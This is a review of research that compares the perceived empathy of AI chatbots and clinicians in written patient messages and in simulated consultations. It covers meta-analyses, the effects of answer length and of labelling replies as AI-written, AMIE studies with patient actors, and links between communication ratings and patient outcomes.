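Results also varied widely around the average of 0.87. I², the estimated share of variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 97%. For the nine GPT-4 studies, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in another such study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 2.1 standard deviations.

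Clinicians did better in two studies, both in dermatology. In one, dermatologists were rated 0.99 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT-3.5. In the other, researchers counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion instead of asking for ratings. Clinicians used more of these statements overall than Google's Med-PaLM 2, although the model's responses contained more statements of compassion. Nobody had prompted the model to be empathetic, and the researchers did not report whether the people counting knew who had written each response.

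A newer meta-analysis from July 2026, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports a larger difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). However, it pooled only four studies, and Howcroft and colleagues also pooled at least three of them: the German comparison, one on multiple sclerosis and one on autism. The article identifies the fourth inconsistently, in one passage as a study of inflammatory bowel disease that found almost no difference, and in another as the study by Ayers and colleagues, which Howcroft and colleagues also pooled.

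The two meta-analyses also disagree about the studies they share. Howcroft and colleagues calculate differences of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for these three, which average 0.80, while the newer review gets about 1.25 when it leaves out the bowel disease study. The multiple sclerosis study might be the reason. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher there on the 50-point CARE measure, a small difference that would look very large if the reviewers treated it as 1.38 standard deviations. The newer review also used no formal tool to assess risk of bias, so it adds little to the earlier estimate.

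### Length and formatting

Chatbots usually write much more than clinicians, and raters may reward the extra words. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) asked 224 people in Germany to score two answers to one question from a health forum. A physiotherapist wrote one in about 55 words, recommending a back care programme without describing any exercises. ChatGPT-4 wrote the other in about 290 words, with three numbered sections, eight bullet points and instructions for each exercise. ChatGPT's answer scored higher for empathy with 86% of participants and for comprehensibility with 87%.

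The gap was largest on whether the length was appropriate, where 87% scored ChatGPT higher and 2% scored the physiotherapist higher. For word choice and sentence structure, only 44% scored ChatGPT higher and 43% saw no difference. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length and structure from that of better communication. Everyone also read the physiotherapist's answer first. Schulz and colleagues think any contrast effect would have worked against ChatGPT, but a sparse first answer could just as easily make a fuller second one look better.

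Answer length could also explain patients' ratings of radiation advice. Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) recruited 328 patients in radiology waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon for *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*. Each patient read ChatGPT-3.5's answer and an official website's answer to one of five questions. Satisfaction with ChatGPT's answers averaged 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale.

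Four of the official answers were roughly 50 to 90 words long, and the fifth was about 265. ChatGPT's lead was largest, at 1.02 points, on the question with the shortest official answer, and was only 0.05 points on the question with the longest. But the longest official answer also discussed the questioner's own scans and told her that the dose from one was very low. Patients may have valued that personal detail more than the length.

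Extra words seem to help mainly when a reply is very short. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the clinicians' portal messages averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Lay readers were more satisfied with the clinicians' longer replies than with their shorter ones, but the length of the AI's replies had no significant effect. Guo and colleagues found no link between word count and overall quality in the diabetes answers they studied. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal and 5 far too long. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 (somewhat short) and the model's 3.4 (somewhat long).

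Newer chatbots' answers may be much longer than is useful. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared answers to 100 questions from a website where patients pay to consult a physician. The physicians' answers averaged 194 words, GPT-4o's 477 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 889. The chatbots' answers were also harder to read, according to the usual readability formulas.

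Limiting the chatbot to a similar length is a more direct test, but few studies have done it. In a breast reconstruction study reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as significantly more empathetic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues. Its brief answers also scored higher than the clinicians', but the difference was not significant (p = 0.125), and the study was too small to rule out a real one. When Pfeiffer-Grötz and colleagues limited ChatGPT and dentists to four short sentences each, patients still found ChatGPT more empathetic. But when Samardzic and colleagues compared chatbot and doctor explanations of an emergency eye visit, matched for length, patients gave the doctors' texts the higher empathy score.

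Length therefore probably explains part of the chatbots' lead, though it is not always an unfair advantage. Exercise instructions are useful to someone with back pain, and cutting them to match a physiotherapist's 55-word reply would make the answer less helpful. But it would be unfair to conclude that the physiotherapist cares less, since they might have written as much if paid to.

### Who wrote the human answers

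The lead also depends on who the chatbot is compared with. The table lists the 13 studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, with the chatbot's lead in standard deviations.

| Who wrote the human answers | From a public website? | Chatbot's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints staff at a hospital | No | 2.08 |
| Physicians on r/AskDocs | Yes | 1.91 |
| Physicians explaining blood tests on Reddit | Yes | 1.44 |
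| Physicians on a German advice platform | Yes | 1.44 |
| Thyroid surgeons | No | 1.42 |
| Mental health professionals on Reddit | Yes | 0.97 |
| Plastic surgeons and their colleagues | No | 0.83 |
| Physicians answering questions about autism | Yes | 0.80 |
| Reception nurses | No | 0.79 |
| Clinic staff answering their own patients | No | 0.48 |
| Rheumatologists | No | 0.23 |
| Neurologists | No | 0.15 |
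| Dermatologists answering their own patients | No | −0.99 |

The simple average is 1.31 for the five studies based on public websites and 0.62 for the other eight. The studies differ in too many other ways for the difference to be a precise estimate of the effect of using forum replies. Still, chatbots probably compare better with forum physicians than they would with a patient's own doctor.

Only two studies in the review had clinicians reply to their own patients with access to the patients' records, and the chatbot's results in those were 0.48 and −0.99. The −0.99 came from the dermatology study, so that study may be an exception more because of who was answering than because it dealt with skin disease. The neurologists' study, the only one to use a validated measure of empathy, had the smallest positive result, 0.15.

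The result of 0.48 comes from *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024). The study took real patient messages from three New York clinics and compared the staff's replies with drafts from GPT-4, which could use details from the patient's record. Sixteen primary care physicians scored both without knowing who had written them. The drafts averaged 3.70 out of 5 for communication style and the staff's replies 3.38, a much smaller gap than on r/AskDocs. The lengths were also closer, at 91 words for the drafts and 65 for the staff's replies.

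Physicians who gave a low score for style criticised the tone of 45% of the staff's replies and 11% of the drafts. They found 18% of the staff's replies too wordy, compared with 48% of the drafts. But the physicians hardly agreed about which replies were good, with an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.09 for communication style. Also, 1.3% of those invited took part.

Portal replies are a fair sample of what patients receive, but they may not show how well a clinician can write. Each extra message adds more than two minutes of work in the records system, according to Small and colleagues. A doctor who has already explained a treatment in person might also send only "Yes, keep taking it", which would look curt to a stranger. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) analysed portal messages in which physicians' replies averaged 66 words and 91% of the questions needed information from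 the patient's record.

Outside raters often can't judge a reply without the patient's record, so Small and colleagues left out about a third of the messages they reviewed. Those may be the messages for which a clinician's knowledge of the patient matters most. Bai and colleagues' study of cancer patients and their own oncologists suggests that this knowledge does matter. The patient panel rated 45% of the oncologists' answers about treatment decisions as mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% of the chatbot's, even though the chatbot's were longer.

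Giving clinicians more time and support would be a fairer test of their ability, and the few studies that come close to doing this have mixed results. The physicians in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* worked at a drug information centre, where a team drafts each answer and a senior physician approves it. Evaluators clearly preferred their answers to those of ChatGPT-3.5, but the evaluators were mostly other doctors, and the study did not score empathy. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, five cardiologists wrote new answers using guidelines and research papers, but evaluators still gave a specialised chatbot higher scores for quality.

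*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals gave an empathy rating of at least 4 out of 5 to about 43% of the physicians' explanations, 42% of the AI's, and 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised.

Judging a single reply can also penalise physicians for good practice. On the paid website, the physicians often replied first with questions about the patient's history, as Burns and colleagues note, while the chatbots listed possible explanations straight away. A rater who sees only that first reply may find the physician unhelpful, although the questions might lead to better advice in the next message.

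### Whether raters can tell who wrote an answer

Raters can recognise a chatbot's style even when the author's name is hidden, as the evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* and most of the diabetes clinicians in the study by Guo and colleagues did. Other raters are less accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 health professionals correctly identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages but only 50% of doctors' messages, no better than chance.

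The radiology patients could hardly tell which answers came from ChatGPT. Jankowski and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether AI had generated each answer. They counted a 6 or 7 for ChatGPT's answer, or a 1 or 2 for the official one, as clear recognition. Patients clearly recognised 33% of ChatGPT's answers and 28% of the official ones, compared with the 29% expected from random ratings. The patients still preferred ChatGPT's answers, so recognising the chatbot can't be the main reason for their preference.

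Text from newer models may be harder to identify as AI-written. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared therapy plans by GPT-5 with plans by experts. The raters identified the AI's plan in only 31.5% of comparisons, significantly below chance, so they mistook it for the expert's more often than not. However, these plans rank situations that a patient fears, and the tone of messages to patients might make AI authorship easier to detect.

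Raters who recognise a chatbot could favour it or mark it down. The medication evaluators preferred the physicians, while the diabetes clinicians preferred the chatbot. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated their satisfaction with language models' answers to medical dilemmas at a median of 4.0 out of 5, both when they knew a model had written the answers and when they didn't, though the two stages used different dilemmas. Failed blinding makes any single result harder to interpret, but there is little sign that it causes the chatbots' higher ratings.

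### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

Patients outside a study may know they are reading a chatbot's words, so researchers have tested the effect of telling them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023. Participants read an invented message about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, and a reply to it.

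Either GPT-3.5 or a team of physicians had written the reply. Regardless of which had written it, the researchers labeled it as AI-written, labeled it as human-written or left it unlabeled. They asked each participant to rate three of the 18 combinations of topic, author and label. Because some labels were false, the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of who patients thought had written it.

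On a five-point scale, replies written by AI scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction than replies written by physicians, and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply or how serious the topic was, so the effects of authorship and label can be added. An AI reply labelled as AI-written should therefore score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a physician's reply labelled as human-written (0.30 − 0.13).

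This advantage is small, and it was measured with three hypothetical messages in a fairly well-educated group. Most participants were satisfied in every condition, including 78% of those who saw an AI label. In a follow-up survey, the most popular of five disclosure statements was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording describes AI as a helper, so it might lower satisfaction less than a statement that AI wrote the whole message.

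Labels had a larger effect in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, which used answers from the study by Ayers and colleagues. Readers gave the chatbot's answers an average empathy rating of 3.65 when they believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 when labeled correctly. The chatbot therefore led by 1.07 points when all the answers were labeled as physicians' and by 0.72 when all were labeled correctly.

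Each reader in that experiment saw only one answer, so the chatbot's longer reply couldn't make the physician's look worse by comparison. This may be one reason the lead was smaller than the 1.50 points that Ayers and colleagues found, though the raters were also lay people instead of clinicians. The exact size of the lead is uncertain, since a separate test in the same article gave a lead of only 0.65. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the stated author, leaving 476 people who were told "chatbot" and 978 who were told "physician". If the groups started out equal, this exclusion may have removed many readers who doubted or overlooked the chatbot label.

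People might react more strongly to learning that AI helped write a message when the message is meant for them. Howcroft and colleagues cite research on online emotional support in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. By contrast, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes four experiments in which outside observers still found AI's messages more compassionate than expert counsellors' after learning who wrote them. Participants in the Duke study only imagined being the patient, so disclosing AI's involvement could lower ratings more in real care.

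### How much of the written advantage survives

Chatbots' best-supported advantage is that people find their replies somewhat more empathetic and satisfying than the short replies clinicians typically post on forums or send through portals. This holds when people can't tell who wrote the reply and, in most of these experiments, when they know that AI did. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It was 1.50 points out of 5 against forum volunteers, but 0.32 for communication style against clinic staff answering their own patients, and about 0.17 for satisfaction at Duke when replies were truthfully labeled. The last two figures are more relevant to a hospital that wants to use AI for patient messages, although both come from 2023 models.

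There is no good evidence that chatbots write more empathetically than clinicians who know the patient and have time to write at similar length. ChatGPT scored higher on the dental answers, the eye patients favoured their doctors, and the intensive care explanations were rated about equal. Chatbots that are rated higher in writing may not be rated higher in speech, and physicians have been rated higher in some spoken consultations.

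Even when patients really do prefer a chatbot's answer, it may be the less helpful one. One question in Jankowski and colleagues' study was how long to wait before trying to conceive after an X-ray of the ovaries or testes. The official answer was that no wait is needed after a diagnostic X-ray. ChatGPT advised seeing a professional and mentioned waits of one to three months after "significant radiation doses", without explaining that a routine X-ray doesn't involve such a dose. Patients gave ChatGPT's answer 5.4 out of 7 for trust and the official answer 4.2.

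## Rating a whole consultation instead of a single answer

A 38-year-old office administrator has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. It seems worse after she eats, she feels sick and burps a lot, and she is starting to worry. She volunteers all this, but she will mention only if asked that she has been taking ibuprofen almost every day for a sore knee. The ibuprofen is probably irritating her stomach. She is afraid she has an ulcer or cancer.

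An invented patient in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* takes ibuprofen for her knee. A single written reply could warn her that ibuprofen can cause stomach pain, but its writer would never learn that she takes it. In a conversation, a rater can see whether the doctor or chatbot asks about her medicines and how they respond to the answer. The rater can also see whether they find out what she is afraid of and return to it if she still sounds worried. Before the end, the doctor or chatbot might check her understanding by asking what she will take for her knee from now on.

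Raters score this case on a 20-point checklist. Six points are for taking the history, including one for reviewing her medicines. Only two are for communication: explaining the probable cause clearly, and giving reassurance and clear instructions for home care. The communication score therefore doesn't show whether anyone asked about the ibuprofen, although asking relevant questions is part of communicating well.

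### Patient actors and set cases

The method comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a practical exam for medical students and doctors. Candidates move through a series of timed stations, often 8 to 12, according to the supplement by Tu and colleagues. At a typical station, an actor plays a patient from a script, and an examiner scores the candidate against a checklist.

To test a chatbot, researchers have an actor play the same patient in two consultations, one with the chatbot and one with a physician, in random order. The actor scores each consultation as soon as it ends. Physicians who took no part usually score the transcript or recording later.

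In a set case, an actor plays the same patient for the chatbot and the physician, with the same facts to uncover and a diagnosis the researchers already know. The two conversations soon diverge because the chatbot and the physician ask different questions. Two actors who play the same case are therefore scoring different conversations, unlike raters of written answers, who can all read the same text.

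### AMIE in text chat

Tu and colleagues used this method to compare AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, with 20 primary care physicians. The study used 159 cases from Canada, the UK and India, and every consultation was a live text chat with a time limit. Three specialists scored each consultation, and the researchers took the median of their scores.

The patient actors rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 items. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 items. The two exceptions were judging correctly when to refer the patient for more urgent care and not inventing information, neither of which concerns communication.

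A count of significant items doesn't show how large the differences were. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a literature review, gives approximate percentages for an earlier, 149-case version of the study. AMIE built rapport in about 80% of consultations and the physicians in about 50%. The gap was much smaller for appropriate language, which AMIE used in about 98% of consultations and the physicians in about 90%.

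AMIE's higher ratings probably reflect how it responded to what patients said, because the physicians seem to have gathered roughly the same useful information. The actors playing the patients wrote about as many words to the physicians as to AMIE. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had asked the questions itself.

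AMIE's messages were also longer and better structured, so length could explain part of its lead, as it could in comparisons of single answers. Tu and colleagues add that physicians are more used to consulting by phone or video than by live chat, and that the study does not represent normal practice. The physicians had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated consultations, in which an automated critic gave feedback on some of the qualities the raters would later score, such as empathy and professionalism.

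A single chat also can't show whether a doctor remembers a patient's worry at the next appointment. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors had three text chats about each case, usually about two days apart, with new information at each visit. Raters can then judge whether the plan changes when the patient's situation changes.

### Physicians ahead in spoken consultations

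Speech removes some of the physicians' disadvantage, since they no longer have to type. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, from May 2026, compared four groups in 120 video consultations, 30 per group:

- three experienced primary care physicians
- AI co-clinician, a Google system in which one program talks to the patient while another plans what to ask
- the same system without the planning program
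- OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, a general voice model.

Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) played the patients in 20 cases and scored each consultation immediately afterwards. They could hear the physician or AI and read a transcript, but could not see a face.

The physicians matched or outscored AI co-clinician on every item of the general rating form. The gap was fairly small for the quality of the treatment plan (90% against 82%). It was among the largest for empathy, for confirming what the patient knew and understood, and for asking about past illnesses and other symptoms. AI co-clinician significantly outscored GPT-Realtime on 13 of the 14 general items, all except empathy.

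On checklists written for each case, the physicians averaged 92% for communication and counselling, and AI co-clinician averaged 75%. The researchers call AI co-clinician "statistically non-inferior" on this measure. That term normally means that a study has ruled out a difference larger than a limit set beforehand, but the methods section mentions only tests for a difference and no such limit. A 17-point gap that might be due to chance is weak evidence that the two communicated equally well.

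The choice of raters may also have favoured the physicians. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, and both groups came from the same two academic medical centres. Some residents may have been scoring senior colleagues whose voices they recognised. The physicians also knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, which may have made them try harder than usual.

### How far the actors agreed

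Two residents each played ten of the cases with the physicians, with AI co-clinician and with GPT-Realtime. The researchers compared the residents' rankings of the three groups using Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties.

| What the residents scored | Kendall's tau-b |
| --- | --- |
| Case checklist, total | 0.915 |
| Case checklist, history-taking | 0.878 |
| Case checklist, communication and counselling | 0.609 |
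| General form, confirming understanding | 0.548 |
| General form, empathy | 0.438 |
| General form, explaining clearly | 0.144 |
| General form, addressing concerns | −0.063 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that the two residents put about 80% of pairs in the same order. GPT-Realtime did much worse than the others on the checklists, so the residents could reach some of this agreement just by noticing the weakest system. On addressing concerns, one resident's ranking did not predict the other's.

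The researchers conclude that narrow, behavioural items are more reproducible than broad ones. That is probably right, but these figures combine two kinds of disagreement. The residents may have had different standards, or the same system may have dealt with a patient's concerns well in one conversation and badly in the other. Having both residents score both recordings would separate the two. The results for empathy and confirming understanding are better supported than those for explaining clearly, though ten cases are too few to measure any of them precisely.

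Members of the research team reviewed the recordings and found that AI co-clinician remained polished and professional even when it left out important questions. In a case of depression, for example, it did not properly screen for self-harm. The physicians spoke less fluently when they were less confident about the condition. A patient might notice that hesitation and ask for a second opinion, but would not get the same cue from AI co-clinician.

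### A faster system and awkward pauses

Three months later, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* reported better results for a new version of AMIE that talks by video. Fifteen professional actors played the patients in 100 cases. For each case, they consulted this version, a text-only version and one of ten primary care physicians over a video call. The physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face. Twenty other physicians scored the consultations, with the same physician scoring all three for a given case.

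Both the actors and the evaluators scored four of the same communication items, shown here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Item | Evaluators: AMIE | Evaluators: physicians | Actors: AMIE | Actors: physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Addressing concerns | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Confirming understanding | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

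The evaluators rated AMIE about 0.10 higher than the physicians on each of the four items, and every difference was statistically significant. The differences in the actors' ratings were smaller, and none was significant, possibly because only the evaluators also judged the diagnosis. AMIE's first choice was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%, which may have improved the evaluators' overall impression of AMIE.

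The actors scored the physicians higher for building a partnership (0.74 against 0.66) and showing interest in the patient as a person (0.77 against 0.67). They scored the two almost equally for rapport. According to the paper's summary, actors preferred physicians for rapport and partnership, but neither difference was significant.

In interviews, seven of the actors described experiences that the scores don't capture. AMIE's silences made some of them uncomfortable. One worried that the connection had failed, and another couldn't tell whether the system had heard or understood. They suggested that AMIE show when it is still processing. They also missed the small talk and natural rhythm of a conversation with a doctor. But they found AMIE thorough and unhurried, even though its consultations were slightly shorter on average than the physicians' (8.9 minutes compared with 9.3).

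Several of the pauses come from the way AMIE takes turns. It waits for a long enough silence before it replies, and it can't speak while the patient does, so it can't murmur "yes" or "go on" as a human listener would. In simulated conversations it took 2.6 seconds on average to respond. When the same researchers ran the design behind AI co-clinician with a newer model, it took 21.4 seconds. If the delays in the May consultations were close to that long, they could account for part of AI co-clinician's low empathy scores.

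The physicians also differed between the two studies. Those in August averaged 4.5 years' experience since finishing their training, and professional actors with no obvious connection to them did the scoring. Better AI alone therefore can't explain why physicians led in May but AMIE led with the August evaluators.

### Ninety-eight clinic patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a preprint from March 2026, covers 98 patients with real symptoms at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, they chatted with a text version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat by screen sharing and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

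About 90% of the patients rated AMIE immediately after the chat. Three physicians from a panel of eight later read each conversation, and the researchers used the median of their scores. The physicians' ratings were almost entirely favourable. On each item, no more than three of the 98 conversations had a borderline median, and the few unfavourable medians concerned gaps in the medical history. However, the median of three scores is favourable whenever two of them are, so it can hide one physician's unfavourable score.

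Patients were mostly favourable too, but they gave lower scores than the physicians on all four items that both groups rated: empathy, understanding the patient's concerns, addressing those concerns and looking after the patient's welfare. Burt and colleagues found the opposite in appointments with English family doctors, perhaps because some patients were reluctant to criticise their own doctor. Patients may not be reluctant to criticise a chatbot, which could explain why the results differ.

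Patients gave neutral answers most often on whether AMIE would keep their information confidential and whether it seemed honest and trustworthy. Fewer than half answered either question favourably, though under 10% answered unfavourably. A neutral answer about confidentiality is reasonable, because a patient can't tell from a conversation where the transcript will go. In interviews, patients asked for clearer information about how the system handled their data, which improving AMIE's tone would not provide.

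All the patients talked to AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether a nurse asking the same questions, or even a good online form, would have received higher or lower ratings. The researchers compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, but not its communication. Patients also felt more positive about AI after the chat, but that change could have come from AMIE, from the supervising physician's attention, or from taking part in a study. The supervisor talked to each patient before the survey and corrected any errors, so the ratings may also partly reflect that conversation.

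The sample left out some of the people who would find such a chat hardest. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to speak English as their main language. The researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. They also replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one halfway through because of delays, so the ratings cover two slightly different systems.

### Can an actor stand in for a worried patient?

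Patients in the Boston clinic tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially for trust. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* takes this as a sign that simulation may have inflated its own communication scores, because actors are not discussing their own health. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier studies used different versions of AMIE and the clinic researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the patient's doctor.

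There are still good reasons to use actors. A real patient can't consult both a chatbot and a physician about the same problem without the first consultation affecting the second. Actors can also play emergencies that would be too dangerous to leave to an untested system. If actors differ from patients only in rating both chatbots and physicians higher by the same amount, the difference between the two ratings will still be about right.

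But actors may not be equally generous to chatbots and physicians. An actor asked whether a chatbot will keep information confidential has no secrets at stake, which can inflate the chatbot's score. Physicians' scores aren't inflated in the same way, because patients already trust them. The actors interviewed for the August study said they would be happy to use AI for minor problems but would want a human for serious ones. If fear makes people want a human, calm actors will overestimate how well a chatbot does with frightened patients.

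Concerns are also easier to find when actors play the patients. The script for the woman with stomach pain includes her fear of cancer and the questions she wants to ask. In the Boston clinic, two people had to leave the study during their chats because they really wanted to discuss problems that were not the reason on their appointment record. One problem was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. A scriptwriter could create a patient who hides the real problem, but would have to think of that possibility first.

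Resident physicians are even less like ordinary patients. They follow instructions for a physical examination precisely and probably describe symptoms in medical terms. They may not notice when an explanation would confuse someone without medical training. Actors' ratings are therefore most useful for comparing systems on what happens in the conversation, such as whether the system asked about medicines. They are weak evidence of how much a sick person would trust the system or feel comforted by it.

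### Does the written advantage carry over to speech?

Raters usually find chatbots more empathetic than clinicians in written exchanges, by 0.87 standard deviations in the analysis by Howcroft and colleagues. The two spoken studies do not consistently show this advantage. Physicians were rated higher in the May study. In the August study, AMIE led in empathy by about 0.5 standard deviations among the evaluators and 0.3 among the actors, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and confidence intervals. The actors' figure could easily be due to chance.

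AMIE's ratings did not fall when it spoke instead of writing. The actors in the August study gave its spoken version 0.76 for empathy and its text version 0.70, and they felt significantly more at ease with the spoken one. AMIE's advantage over physicians in text may shrink in speech mainly because the physicians improve. A pilot for the August study tested this, with AMIE and physicians each handling 20 cases by text, by audio and by video. The physicians' overall scores rose from 56% in text to 67% in audio, while AMIE's barely changed, from 72% to 74%.

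However, most of that improvement came from better history-taking and examination, and the physicians' communication scores stayed at 70% to 73% in all three formats. A language model did the scoring from transcripts, which don't capture tone of voice or awkward silences. So although the pilot suggests that typing makes physicians less thorough, it can't show whether typing also makes them seem less kind.

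Speech also requires a kind of empathy that text does not, because a frightened person may say "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. In automated tests, AMIE scored only 29% on recognising patients' emotional state and expression. Tests with actors who state their worries aloud may rarely expose that weakness.

Neither study fully tested how well physicians communicate, because the patients couldn't see them. One actor said that not seeing the provider's face made it hard to build a connection. In an ordinary video appointment, patients would see the doctor nod, smile or look concerned, so the August results may understate how empathetic physicians seem in practice.

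## From ratings to patient outcomes

Raters can score a consultation as soon as it ends, but the patient still has to act on it. A hospital that picks a chatbot because of its high ratings is relying on three assumptions:

- A chatbot with higher ratings communicates better.
- Better communication helps patients understand their situation and decide what to do.
- Patients who understand and decide better stay healthier.

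The reply that raters prefer could improve the health of the man with blood in his stool by explaining clearly why he needs a test. He could realise that piles are only one possibility and book the test, and a doctor could remove a growth before it turns into cancer. But the raters may have preferred the reply only because it was longer. He may also understand it and still put off the test out of fear, or he may have piles after all, in which case his health is the same whichever reply he read.

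Even if all three assumptions are true, the link between ratings and health could be weak. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ratings correlate at 0.5 with how well a chatbot communicates, communication correlates at 0.5 with how well patients understand, and understanding correlates at 0.3 with later health. If nothing else connects ratings with health, the correlation between them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. A study would need about 1,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, so a small study that finds no link is weak evidence that no link exists.

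### Communication and health in ordinary medicine

Researchers can test whether a doctor's communication affects health by training some clinicians to communicate differently and comparing their patients with other clinicians' patients. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) combined 13 randomised trials that measured health outcomes such as blood pressure or pain scores. The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen patient from the better-communication group would do better than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if communication made no difference.

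*Effects of Empathic and Positive Communication in Healthcare Consultations* (Howick, Moscrop et al., 2018) reviewed 28 trials with 6,017 patients. In seven trials of empathic consultations, patients did better by 0.18 standard deviations on a mixture of pain, anxiety and satisfaction. Satisfaction is itself a rating, so that figure is not purely an effect on health. Encouraging patients to expect a good result had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, and 0.18 on physical outcomes.

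These effects are worth having because better communication requires few resources and doctors see millions of patients. But the trials tested a change in clinicians' behaviour, not whether the clinicians whom raters scored highest had the healthiest patients. The strongest result came from positive messages, such as telling a patient that a treatment is likely to work, which a rating item on empathy might not measure. If part of the benefit comes from knowing that another person cares, a chatbot may not be able to reproduce that part.

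*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a well-known study, found that more satisfied patients fared worse. It followed almost 52,000 US adults after they had answered five questions about their care, four of which concerned how doctors communicated, such as whether they listened and explained things clearly. The most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, about 9% higher spending and a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter. One possible reason is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs.

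Critics think illness is a likelier explanation. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may value them more, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove that difference. In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data from the same survey. Satisfaction was associated with deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not with deaths that it could have. If pleasing patients led to harmful treatment, one would expect the reverse. Of the five questions, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time was significantly associated with mortality, as might happen if doctors give more time to people who are very ill. More than half of respondents also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single score is a poor measure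 of someone's care over several years.

Fenton and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that satisfaction is dangerous, but they provide no evidence that patients who rate their doctors' communication highly live longer.

### What happened when people used a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people understand an illness and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

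The 1,298 participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers counted a response as naming a relevant condition if anything the participant wrote matched the doctors' list. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
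| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of responses. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. Participants with a model picked the right level of care in less than 44.2% of responses, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

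The models were not good at choosing the level of care even when they had the whole scenario, so the participants were not responsible for all of the wrong choices. The table shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone and 69% of the time in conversation, while the participants named one in below 34.5% of their own answers. The larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

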